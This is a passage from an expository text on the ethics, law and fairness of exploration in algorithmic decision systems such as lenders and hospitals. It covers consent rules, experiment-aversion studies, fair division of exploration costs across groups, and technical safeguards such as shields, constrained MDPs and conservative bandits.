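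An exploring system almost never has theoretical equipoise, because exploration means choosing the option with the worse estimate, but it may well have clinical equipoise. Suppose drug A has cured 55 of 100 patients and drug B 50 of 100. The system rates A higher, but the 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from −9 to +19 percentage points, so experts could reasonably favour either. If the same cure rates hold after 10,000 patients on each drug, the interval runs from about 4 to 6 points. Prescribing B to learn more about its cure rate would then need some other justification. A system that explores at a constant rate will keep prescribing B past this point. Deciding when to stop can be painful, as it was in the trials of ECMO, a form of artificial heart-lung support, for newborn babies. A lender that rates Ella at 0.9 based on thousands of similar borrowers has no comparable uncertainty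 to justify exploration.

American research law would probably not have protected her. The Common Rule, the federal policy on human subjects, applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Where the rule applies, an institutional review board must normally approve the study and participants must give informed consent, although a board can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies.

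A bank that explores with its own money falls outside the rule because the work isn't federally funded. It could also say that it wants to learn which of its own applicants will repay, not anything general about borrowers. Hospitals use a similar argument when they classify a project as "quality improvement". If a federally funded university ran the same lending lottery to publish findings about credit, it would probably need a review board, even though Ella's risk would be the same. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* describes the same divide in online experiments, where research institutions need ethical review and companies don't. Drug trials are an important exception because the Food and Drug Administration's own consent rules can apply whoever funds the trial.

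The EU AI Act requires more, but only for tests before a system's release. A developer generally needs people's informed consent to test a high-risk system listed in Annex III on them. It must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how to have a decision reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. A national authority has to approve the plan, and the test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test doesn't harm the people involved.

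Under these rules Ella could have declined to take part, or had the lender's refusal reversed. But on the most natural reading, a lender that puts its system into service and then explores for ten years isn't running such a test, so it doesn't need this consent. It has only the ordinary duties under the act and the GDPR.

The best reply to the consent objection is that people rarely consent to the alternative either. Meyer (2015) argues that an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing policy A on everyone. She calls the contrary instinct the "A/B illusion", after A/B tests, in which each person gets one of two options. The greedy lender that refused all self-employed applicants was also acting on an untested belief, without asking them. This is a good argument for lending to a few of them, but it can't justify refusing Ella, because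 nobody was proposing to refuse everyone at 0.9.

If asked for consent, most applicants just below the cut-off would presumably accept an extra chance of a loan, although the lender should tell them that its own model predicts they are unlikely to repay. Hardly anyone who had already qualified would accept a 1% chance of refusal in return for nothing. If the lender made consent a condition of applying, applicants would sign, but they would have little real choice.

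### What people object to

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the A/B illusion exists in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he printed it on every doctor's badge, some that he put up posters, and some that he ran an experiment assigning patients at random to one or the other. Each participant rated one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge and 4.35 for the poster, but 2.74 for the experiment.

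In another study, participants read about a walk-in clinic where patients saw whichever doctor was free, and each doctor always prescribed the same one of two approved drugs. Patients therefore got a drug more or less by chance with or without an experiment. Participants still rated the experiment lower, although in a repeat with a different panel the gap was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. Healthcare workers showed the same pattern as the public. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues coded the written comments, 18% of those who judged an experiment complained that patients had not consented or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who judged a plain policy, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

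Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2018), in *Critical Condition*, asked about companies, with questions such as "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" They concluded that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than the worst policy in it. In a later critique, *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) illustrated the point with two desserts. Suppose one contains dairy, which 30% of guests can't eat, and the other contains peanuts, which a different 30% can't eat. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of guests, but serving one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them objects to experiments.

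Meyer and colleagues asked each participant about only one decision, so their data didn't show which policy each person liked least. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this by pairing answers from different people, using a correlation measured in 99 new participants. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.44 for the least-liked policy and 3.48 for the experiment. They thought the two medical scenarios had a different flaw, because only the descriptions of the experiment showed a doctor unsure how to treat patients, or a director withholding a reminder that might save lives.

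In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues settled the statistical question by having 1,955 people rate the two policies and the experiment.

| Scenario | Each person's lower-rated policy (mean) | Experiment (mean) | Ranked experiment best | Ranked experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
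| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Overall, 24% called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. The desserts can't explain those answers. But people were divided, and in the walk-in clinic scenario a majority ranked the experiment first.

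The strength of experiment aversion probably depends a lot on wording. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, discuss a study by Mazar and colleagues that reproduced the original result but found it inconsistently in six altered versions. Mazar and colleagues concluded that the aversion doesn't generalise. Bas and colleagues reply that each version changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish how often the aversion appears outside the original scenarios.

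Both groups of researchers studied choices between policies that most people accept. Meyer and colleagues say many ethicists would condemn assigning patients to a treatment already known to be worse, and Ella's refusal is closer to that case. If Mislavsky and colleagues are right, people will judge an exploring lender by the worst thing it does, which is refusing applicants it believes will repay. Some people will also object to the experiment itself if Meyer and colleagues are right.

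The form of the lottery may matter too. Research on random procedures, including work by the economists Eliaz and Rubinstein, suggests that people find some fairer than others, and Lee and colleagues report that this depends partly on how conventional or familiar the method is. Sampling a model from a probability distribution inside a bank's computer is less familiar than drawing names from a drum in public, even if both give an applicant the same odds.

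## Which groups bear the cost of exploration

Epsilon-greedy exploration spreads its costs evenly, because every applicant the model favours runs the same small risk of a random refusal. Most other methods explore more on some people than on others. If those people mostly belong to one race or age group, that group pays for knowledge that everyone uses. Ordinary regret can't show this, because it adds up the losses without recording who suffered them. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, therefore calculate it separately for each group g:

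$$R_T^{g}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}(g_t=g)\,\big(\mu(a_t^{*})-\mu(a_t)\big)\right]$$

As before, a_t is the action taken, a_t* is the best one available, and μ is an action's average reward. The term 1(g_t = g) equals 1 if person t belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, so each group's regret counts only its own members' losses. Baek and Farias proved that a system with the lowest possible total regret can leave one group no better off than if it had learned alone.

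### Two groups of patients and one inferior drug

Baek and Farias's simplest example has two groups and three actions. Suppose the actions are drugs, and patients in group A can take drug 1 or 2, while patients in group B can take drug 1 or 3. Drugs 1, 2 and 3 have average benefits of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, the values they used in a simulation, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Doctors already know how good drugs 2 and 3 are. Drug 1 is the worst choice for both groups, but the system has to give it to some patients to learn this.

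Drug 1 falls short of the best alternative by 0.5 for a group A patient and by 0.7 for a group B patient. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that a policy that learns reliably needs about (2/Δ²) log T trials to rule out an option that falls short by Δ. Group A therefore needs 8 log T trials and group B about 4.1 log T, because the shortfall is smaller in group A. If each group learns alone, multiplying the shortfall by the number of trials gives a regret of 4 log T for A and about 2.86 log T for B.

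If the groups pool their data, 8 log T trials are enough for both. Running them all on group A adds 4 log T of regret, compared with 5.6 log T on group B, so the policy with the lowest total regret experiments only on group A. Group B benefits from the results without incurring any regret from the trials, while group A incurs as much regret as it would if group B didn't exist.

A standard upper-confidence method does this automatically, because its optimistic estimate for drug 1 rises slowly while nobody takes the drug. When the estimate passes 0.5, the next group A patient gets drug 1, the margin of error shrinks, and the estimate falls again. The estimate almost never reaches 0.7, so group B patients almost never get the drug. In a simulation of 3,000 decisions, averaged over 500 runs, group B's regret stayed nearly constant after about the first 200 decisions.

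The general theorem is that the group whose best available option is worst gains nothing from pooling in the long run, regardless of its size. The problem disappears if drug 1 is group A's best drug, because group A's patients would then take it anyway and group B could learn from them without making anyone worse off.

### Dividing the burden

To find a fairer division, Baek and Farias turn to the theory of bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. They define a group's gain, u_g, as its regret when learning alone minus its regret under the shared policy, with both divided by log T. The Nash solution is the policy that maximises

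$$\sum_{g}\log u_g$$

which is the same as maximising the product of the gains. If one group gains nothing, its logarithm is minus infinity, so the policy that experiments only on group A gets the worst possible score. In plain words, the burden should shift from one group to another as long as the first group's gain rises by a larger percentage than the second group's falls.

Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. It leaves no way to help one group without hurting another, treats groups in identical positions equally, doesn't depend on the units of measurement, and doesn't change when an unchosen option is removed.

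In the drug example, if a share s of the trials falls on group B, group A gains 4s and group B gains 2.86 − 5.6s. The product of these gains is largest when s is about 0.26. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) uses a different standard and minimises the regret of whichever group has the most. In this example, that would give both groups the same regret.

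| Who takes drug 1 | A's regret (× log T) | B's regret (× log T) | Total (× log T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Only group A (lowest total) | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| A 74%, B 26% (Nash solution) | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| A 58%, B 42% (lowest maximum) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Both fairer policies do more harm in total because they move some trials to patients who lose more from them. A group B patient who gets drug 1 under the Nash solution could fairly object that a trial on a group A patient would have taught the doctors just as much with less harm. Baek and Farias say that whether it is wrong to concentrate exploration on one group depends on the application.

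They measure the extra harm by the "price of fairness", the fraction of the saving from pooling that the fair policy gives up. In the drug example it is (2.86 − 2.45)/2.86, or 14%, in the long run. In the simulation it was 6.5% after 3,000 decisions. For G groups, they prove that

$$\text{price of fairness}\le 1-r\,\frac{2\sqrt{G}-1}{G}$$

Each group has a maximum gain, which is the most it could gain without leaving another group worse off than that other group would be alone. The ratio r is the smallest of these maximum gains divided by the largest. In the example, r is 0.71, so the bound is 35%. With r = 1, the bound rises to 47% for ten groups and 81% for a hundred.

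Baek and Farias call this price of fairness small, but in their simulations it depended on which options each group could use. When they assigned options to groups at random, the median price was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. When one group could use every option and each of the others could use only two, the median was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

How much groups gain by sharing exploration also depends on how many options they have in common. Blanchard and Goyal show that pooling achieves nothing if the groups have no options in common. If they share all of them, each group's worst-case regret falls by a factor of the square root of the number of groups, so a hundred groups could cut it to a tenth. Their algorithm comes close to the best possible result by limiting how much each group may lose to exploration in a round. Groups whose uncertain options look much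 worse than their current best one therefore do less of the exploring.

### Warfarin doses by race and age

Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries, whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The system chose a low dose (under 3 mg a day), a medium dose or a high dose (over 7 mg a day), and was rewarded when that range contained the right dose. The study does not name the races. The figures below are long-run regret divided by log T.

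| Patients | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Pooling data across races cut total regret by more than half, but race C got only 7.6 of the 100.4 units saved. The Nash solution more than tripled race C's saving, to 24.6, and reduced the total saving by just 0.8%. Race B bore the whole cost, as its saving fell from 69.2 to 49.4, while race A's rose slightly, from 23.7 to 25.6. The change was smaller for age. The under-70s' saving rose from 13.1 to 15.4, and the total saving fell by about 6%. (The paper's text names race B and the older patients as the ones who gained, but its table shows the opposite.)

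Baek and Farias fitted a model to the records and calculated what each policy would do in the long run if the model were exactly right. No patient received a dose in this study. Their reward also gives all wrong doses the same score, although an overdose of a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

The Nash solution would also require a hospital to use patients' race, because it has to track how much exploration each racial group has undergone. The dosing model itself didn't use race, according to Baek and Farias's discussion. Under the Nash solution, two patients with identical medical data could have different chances of an exploratory dose because of their race. A lender that allocated exploratory refusals this way would risk a disparate-treatment claim.

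### When a majority makes a minority worse off

In the drug example, pooling neither helped nor harmed group A. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues constructed a case in which sharing a system with a majority harms a minority (*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, 2018). A navigation system sends drivers over one of two bridges without knowing which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and the rest can use either. The system can choose a bridge only for these last drivers, who make up one in 400 of all drivers.

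The system uses upper confidence bounds, so it favours the bridge with fewer records. That is the bottom bridge when everyone uses the system, but it would be the top bridge if only the minority did. The majority's presence therefore sends minority drivers to the slower bridge if the top one is faster, and helps them if the bottom one is faster.

In the harmful case, the minority's regret grows with the square root of T, but it would have stayed below a constant if the algorithm had served the minority alone. Raghavan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, because the two cases produce records too similar to tell apart. The drivers' interests don't conflict, since the same bridge is best for everyone who can choose.

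The losses in this example are tiny, however. The bridges differ in average reward by only 1/√T. With a million drivers, the difference is 0.001, while each bridge's average reward is about 0.5. About 2,500 drivers have a choice, so if all of them took the slower bridge, the minority would lose 2.5 units of reward in total.

Baek and Farias object that the example works only because the gap between the bridges depends on a time horizon fixed in advance. If the bridges stay the same and the system keeps running, it eventually identifies the faster one. This imposes no extra burden, because other drivers have to cross both bridges anyway. In the long run, the majority's presence can only help the minority.

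The objection is correct, but the long run may be very long. With a gap of 0.001 and the smallest uncertainty bonus the theorem covers, the system would need roughly a billion drivers before it switched to the faster bridge. With a gap of 0.1, it would still need about 50,000. Many clinical trials enroll far fewer people, so all their patients could fall within the early period that Baek and Farias treat as insignificant.

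Raghavan and colleagues also found conditions under which a greedy policy almost removes the effect. The average reward must depend linearly on the data, with the same weights for both groups. Each feature of each option must include some independent random variation, with standard deviation ρ. The system must also update in batches of Y cases, where the minimum Y grows in proportion to 1/ρ², apart from logarithmic terms. The greedy policy's regret for the minority, averaged over the plausible values of the weights, is then at most

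$$Y\cdot R_{\min}(T)+\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho^{2}}\right)$$

Here d is the number of features, and the last term leaves out constants and logarithms. R_min is the minority's regret under any other algorithm, calculated with or without the majority, whichever is lower.

The greedy policy does well because varied cases provide the information that exploration otherwise would. If the system has results for two cases, it can average them to estimate the result for a case halfway between. With enough variation, one batch contains the equivalent of a trial of any option. The bridges have no such variation, so crossing one gives no information about the other.

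This guarantee can be weak. If ρ is 0.1, then 1/ρ² is 100, so the bound allows the greedy policy a regret on the order of a hundred times R_min. The conditions also suit features such as income better than yes-or-no facts such as a gene variant, and Baek and Farias reduced every feature in the warfarin study to two values. The theorem doesn't apply to a greedy lender, because a refused loan produces no outcome to learn from (the problem of selective labels).

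### When the group that pays is also the group that gains

The fewer records a system has about a group, the more it learns from each exploratory decision about a member of that group. The group that undergoes the most exploration may therefore gain the most from it. Whether the gain outweighs the harm depends largely on how an exploratory decision affects the person.

In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, exploring meant interviewing an applicant, which benefits the applicant. The exploring algorithm gave more interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. This disadvantaged the company, which made fewer hires than with the greedy algorithm, and the applicants whose places went to others. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm's data, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. It differed from the version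 with those data mainly in selecting more Asian and fewer white applicants.

Unfamiliar files can also come from non-minority applicants. Li and colleagues point out that white and Asian applicants may receive large exploration bonuses if their education and work histories are more varied.

If the exploratory decision is a refusal or an inferior drug, it harms the people who receive it but may help later members of their group. This puts small groups at a disadvantage, because answering a question takes as many trials in a small group as in a large one. Suppose it takes 100 trials to find out whether a drug suits a certain kind of patient. If 10,000 such patients arrive each year, 1% of the first year's patients take part, but if only 200 arrive, half of them do. In the smaller group, only 100 patients benefit from the trials if the hospital replaces the drug after a year, while 1,900 benefit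 if it uses the drug for ten years.

A small group can avoid most exploratory trials if it responds to treatment as other patients do, because those patients' records can then show which treatments work. If it responds differently, the evidence can come only from its own members, and without exploration they will keep getting treatment designed for other people. Exploration is most valuable to the group in this case, but it also places the greatest burden on its members.

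Li and colleagues add that exploration is worth more when the initial data are sparse or conditions change. They report that their exploring algorithms learned more effectively about simulated changes in applicants' quality.

The group also has to benefit from what the system learns about it. *Ethical Bandits* (Rombach, Liberali and Li, 2025) studies websites that have room for only a few products or news articles and are not allowed to use sensitive data about visitors. A standard bandit then learns what the majority likes and shows it to everyone, so minority visitors take part in the experiment and see less of what they want afterwards. The paper proposes adjusting each item's chance of appearing with weights that reflect a chosen principle of fairness, without giving the algorithm any visitor's group. It tests this method on click records from a randomised trial at Yahoo, where a bad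 choice does a visitor very little harm. A lender that has to apply one rule to all applicants could have the same problem with much more at stake.

Neither the hiring study nor the Yahoo study followed a group through years of live decisions, so there is little direct evidence on whether groups that get worse decisions during exploration eventually benefit from it. A hospital or lender could collect some by counting the exploratory decisions in each group and checking whether later members of that group get better results, although it can't observe the group's true regret.

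## Technical limits on exploration and what each leaves open

Designers can limit exploration before anyone reviews an individual decision. Some technical limits hold in every case, some hold with a stated probability, and some hold only on average over many people. Each depends on something the designer supplies, such as a list of forbidden actions, a model of how patients respond, or records of past decisions, and may not hold if that input is wrong.

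### Forbidden actions

The simplest guardrail is an action mask, a set of rules that set the probability of certain actions to zero in certain cases. A hospital's mask might rule out penicillin for anyone with a recorded allergy to it, so the system would never try it on those patients, however much it explored. The mask can't protect a patient whose allergy isn't on file, or guard against a danger that nobody thought to list. Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy* compares power grids with medicine here. Engineers know the physics of a grid well enough to remove the actions that would cut off the power, but doctors know much less about how a body will respond.

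A shield also blocks actions that would cause harm several steps later. It checks each proposed action against a model of how actions lead from one state to the next, and substitutes a permitted action if the proposed one could lead to harm. For example, a shield would block a drug that is harmless today but makes tomorrow's operation dangerous, whereas a mask might allow it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) developed shielding for reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the shielded systems performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, but somebody first had to build an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields have seen little use because building these models takes a lot of engineering work and expertise in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving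 that a system meets a specification. The paper offers a software tool called Tempest to make this easier, along with ready-made models of some small simulated grid worlds, but a hospital would still have to model its own patients.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, studied what a shield can guarantee when its model is exactly right. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a problem in which actions change later states.) If the acceptable probability of disaster is zero, a shield can stop every unsafe policy without interfering with any safe one. But almost every drug has a tiny chance of killing the patient, so a zero-risk shield might block nearly all treatment. Heck and colleagues proved that, for any acceptable probability between zero and one, there are problems in which no shield can stop every unsafe policy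 without interfering with a safe one.

A shield has information only about the current case. Suppose an illness has two equally common types. A risky treatment seriously harms 10% of patients of either type, the alternative harms nobody, and the hospital accepts harm to at most 5% of patients overall. A policy can then give the risky treatment to all patients of one type, but not to all patients of both. When the system proposes it for a type 1 patient, the shield has no way to determine what the system would have done for a type 2 patient. If the shield allows the treatment for both types, harm can reach 10%. If it blocks the treatment for one type, it interferes with a policy that gives the treatment only to that type and would have stayed within the limit.

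Many practical shields check one action at a time, which lets small risks add up. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the safest course has a 10% chance of disaster, and the system can take up to two detours, each with its own 10% chance. Either detour raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. A shield that tolerates an increase of this size at each step lets the system take both detours, and the total risk becomes 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

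They also built shields that do keep to the limit. The most cautious assumes the worst about everything it can't observe, and in their experiments it permitted only what a zero-risk shield would have. A more useful version blocks each risky choice the first time the system proposes it, then calculates whether allowing that choice would keep the total risk within the limit. If so, it allows the choice from the next episode (for example, the next patient's course of treatment). This version was significantly more permissive and just as safe, but it can need a very large record of past choices, and it still relies on an accurate model.

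*ProSh* (2025) does not need a model supplied in advance. The system learns to estimate the danger of its actions, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. This is a serious weakness for exploration, because the estimates are likely to be worst at the start, when the system has the most to learn. The proofs also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of patients.

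### Rules about groups of decisions

Some rules apply to several decisions together, such as the limits Henderson and colleagues mention on how many facilities an agency may audit in one area. A fixed mask can't enforce such a limit, because no single audit is forbidden in itself.

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, designed shields to limit the gap between two groups. The shield uses each person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It ensures on every run that the gap is below a set limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, whereas most earlier methods ensured this only on average.

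Their running example is a company that hires a bilingual team and wants the numbers of A speakers and B speakers to differ by no more than 10% of the team. Suppose the company has filled 19 of 20 posts with 11 A speakers and 8 B speakers. The shield must turn down every A speaker for the last post, even one the model rates far above the other candidates. To meet the group limit, the shield overrides the model's recommendations for individuals, as an exploratory decision does. A lender that used such a shield to balance approvals by race or sex would also risk a disparate-treatment claim.

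*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces these abrupt interventions with random ones that become more likely as the decisions drift from a target. Suppose the target approval rate is 50%, the rate so far is μ, and the shield flips a decision that would add to the drift with probability 2(μ − 0.5)². If the rate has fallen to 40%, the shield turns 2% of refusals into approvals, and at 30% it turns 8% of them. If the rate has risen to 60%, it turns 2% of approvals into refusals. A lender that removed random refusals from its exploration could therefore bring them back with its fairness shield.

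After an initial period, an energy shield keeps the running rate within a tolerated range with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. The guarantee is weaker if the underlying decision-maker changes over time, as a system that keeps learning does.

### Limits that hold on average

A constrained Markov decision process assigns each decision a cost as well as a reward, and limits the expected total cost:

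$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and d is the limit. The cost might be 1 for an impermissible decision and 0 otherwise. The designer must be able to recognise and score a violation, but doesn't need to list every action that could cause one.

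A policy can satisfy this constraint overall while seriously violating the limit for some individuals. Suppose a hospital gives each of its 1,000 patients one dose and allows dangerous overdoses in at most 1% of cases. Ten of the patients have kidney disease. A policy that always overdoses those ten and no one else has an overdose rate of 10/1,000, or 1%, which exactly meets the limit. A policy that gives every patient a 1% risk of overdose also meets it. Similarly, the lender with 60,000 approvable applicants could refuse 600 of them at random each year and comply with a 1% limit on such refusals.

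Henderson and colleagues' doubt about using such limits in law seems justified, because a court hearing a case brought by one of the ten overdosed patients will give little weight to the fact that the other 990 were not overdosed.

Another problem with the formula is that the best policy will break the rule as often as the limit permits if doing so brings in more reward. A limit of zero rules out violations, because costs can't be negative and so can't cancel out in the average. But that is a complete ban, with the same drawback as a zero-risk shield. A separate 1% limit for patients with kidney disease would stop the hospital from overdosing all ten of them, though each could still face a 1% risk. A system that doesn't yet know the costs has to estimate them, so it may exceed any of these limits while it learns.

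### Staying close to a known baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues introduced conservative bandits in 2016 for decision-makers who already have a policy that works and don't want to lose much while they look for a better one. The designer supplies the existing policy, whose average reward is μ₀, and chooses the fraction α of that reward that the system may give up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then satisfies

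$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0\qquad\text{for every } t$$

where μ(a_s) is the average reward of the action taken at decision s. Before it explores, the system works out the lowest plausible total if the new action turns out badly. If that total would fall below the limit, the system follows the existing policy instead.

For example, suppose a standard drug cures half of all patients and α is 0.1. After nine patients have received the standard drug, the expected number of cures is 4.5. The system may then give the tenth patient an untested drug, because even if that drug cures nobody, 4.5 is still 90% of the five cures expected from ten standard treatments. If the new drug produces good results, its lowest plausible cure rate rises and the system can use it more often.

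The limit applies to the total across patients, so the tenth patient may still get a useless drug. The other nine patients' recoveries offset his poor outcome in the total but do not help him. The total can also fall below the limit. If δ is 0.05 and twenty hospitals run the method independently, the guarantee allows an average of one to break the limit at some point.

Safe bandits apply a limit to each decision rather than to the total across decisions. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis published a version in 2019 for problems in which the unknown quantities depend linearly on the data. The system starts with actions known to be safe and tries others only when the evidence shows, with high probability, that they are safe too.

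Suppose the average severity of a side effect equals θ times the dose in milligrams, and must not exceed 10. If doctors know only that θ is between 0.5 and 2, the system can try doses up to 5 mg. Once the results narrow θ to between 0.8 and 1.25, it can go up to 8 mg. This is a much better guarantee for the individual patient, but it depends on severity being proportional to dose. If the drug is mild up to 7 mg and toxic above that, doctors can't tell from the results at 5 mg, and the system may poison someone at 8 mg. The guarantee also covers only the average severity at each dose, so an unusually sensitive patient may suffer more. In intensive care, there may be no safe action to start from.

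### Choosing whom to explore on

Under the semi-logistic policy, a lender never refuses an applicant in order to explore, even if its model is wrong, as long as exploratory loans have their own budget. The policy doesn't protect borrowers who default. A lender can also restrict exploration to applicants whose confidence interval includes the approval threshold.

Restricting exploration to uncertain cases leaves confident mistakes uncorrected. The self-employed applicants in the earlier example had a true repayment rate of 80%, but the lender's model estimated it at 60%, and the lender needed 70% to break even. If the margin of error is 15 percentage points, the interval runs from 45% to 75%. That includes the break-even rate, so some of these applicants get loans and the lender discovers its mistake. If the margin is 5 points, the interval stops at 65% and the lender never tests the estimate.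 Margins of error are often too narrow because the usual formulas assume that the model has the right mathematical form.

Lee and colleagues recommend basing the amount of exploration on the level of uncertainty and the decision-maker's appetite for risk. This leaves out the applicant's appetite for risk, even though one default is harder for a family to absorb than a hundred are for a bank.

### Relying on varied applicants

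The guarantee that Kannan and colleagues proved for greedy learning holds even if an adversary chooses each case to mislead the system, provided that random noise with standard deviation σ then alters every feature. If there are d features and all actions share one set of weights, total regret over T decisions is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{\sigma^{2}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. With ten features and σ = 0.1, this comes to 100,000 after 100,000 decisions, or an average loss of 1 per decision, as much as a repaid loan earns in the simple lending example. After ten million decisions, the average loss is at most about 0.1. A greedy system may do much better than this worst case, but few lenders or hospitals make enough decisions for the bound to reassure them.

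The proof requires diversity, meaning that the cases in which the system chooses an action must vary enough for their outcomes to reveal every weight. If each action has its own weights, the proof also requires a margin condition, under which the system's estimates have a reasonable chance of ranking an action best when it is best. Otherwise, the system will stop choosing that action and learn nothing more about it.

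Kannan and colleagues mention lending and bail among their motivating examples, but their conditions fit neither well. A refused loan earns zero whatever the applicant is like, so refusals reveal none of the weights and fail the diversity condition. In the version with separate weights, the number of initial observations required also grows without limit as any action's weights approach zero, and the weights for refusal are all exactly zero. Applied literally to lending, the theorem therefore gives no finite number of initial loans that would be enough.

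Variation among applicants can still partly replace exploration. Suppose the average self-employed applicant scores 0.2 below the approval threshold. If individual scores are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2.3% of self-employed applicants get loans, and the lender can learn from their repayments that the model underrates the group. If the standard deviation is 0.05, only about 3 in 100,000 get loans. In the earlier example, every self-employed applicant had the same estimate, so none got a loan.

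A lender can check for this problem by counting how many applicants from each group its current policy approves. If the only applicants approved from a group have unusually strong files, the lender also has to assume that what it learns from them applies to the rest of the group.

### Learning from past decisions

Interconnects suggests restricting reinforcement learning to offline learning in some areas, with occasional updates instead of continual ones. Before anyone uses the resulting policy, an analyst estimates from the same kind of records how well it would perform. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and the basic method is the propensity weighting described earlier, also called importance weighting:

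$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here π₀ is the policy that made the n recorded decisions, π is the new policy, and r_i is the reward from decision i. Suppose the new policy would approve everyone in a certain group. If the old policy approved them with a propensity of 0.01, each recorded approval counts 100 times. If the propensity was zero, the records contain no approvals from which to estimate the reward.

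Even a propensity of 0.01 may be too low to be useful. Suppose the records contain 200 applicants of this kind, all of whom would have repaid, so the true average reward from approving them is 1. The old policy would have approved about two of them. The formula gives 100/200 = 0.5 with one approval, 1 with two, and 1.5 with three, which is more than any loan can earn. There is a 13% chance of no approvals, in which case the formula gives zero. The estimate is correct on average over many such data sets, but the lender has only one data set, so its estimate may be far from 1.

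Analysts can use a model to predict the missing outcomes. A doubly robust estimator combines these predictions with importance weights, and with enough data it gives the right answer if either the model or the propensities are correct. Where the propensity was zero, however, the estimate depends entirely on the model's guesses about people the lender never lent to.

Offline methods often avoid relying on such guesses by using deliberately low estimates for actions that are rare in the records, or by keeping the new policy close to the old one. Gazi and colleagues describe this conservatism as a central principle of the field. It protects people from a policy that looks good only because there is little data to test it against. But if a bank's loan officers never lent to the self-employed, a system trained conservatively on their files probably won't lend to them either.

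Records can also be misleading when they leave out why people made their decisions. Henderson and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Those patients did die less often, but only because hospitals had treated them quickly and thoroughly. A system that used this model to decide who could wait for treatment would endanger people with asthma even if it never explored.

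Henderson and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about how to measure these systems' performance and put confidence intervals on it. They suggest that a public agency may have to build in enough exploration to check how well its system works. An agency that chose offline learning to avoid experimenting on people might then need an experiment to evaluate the resulting system.

### Lower risk means slower learning

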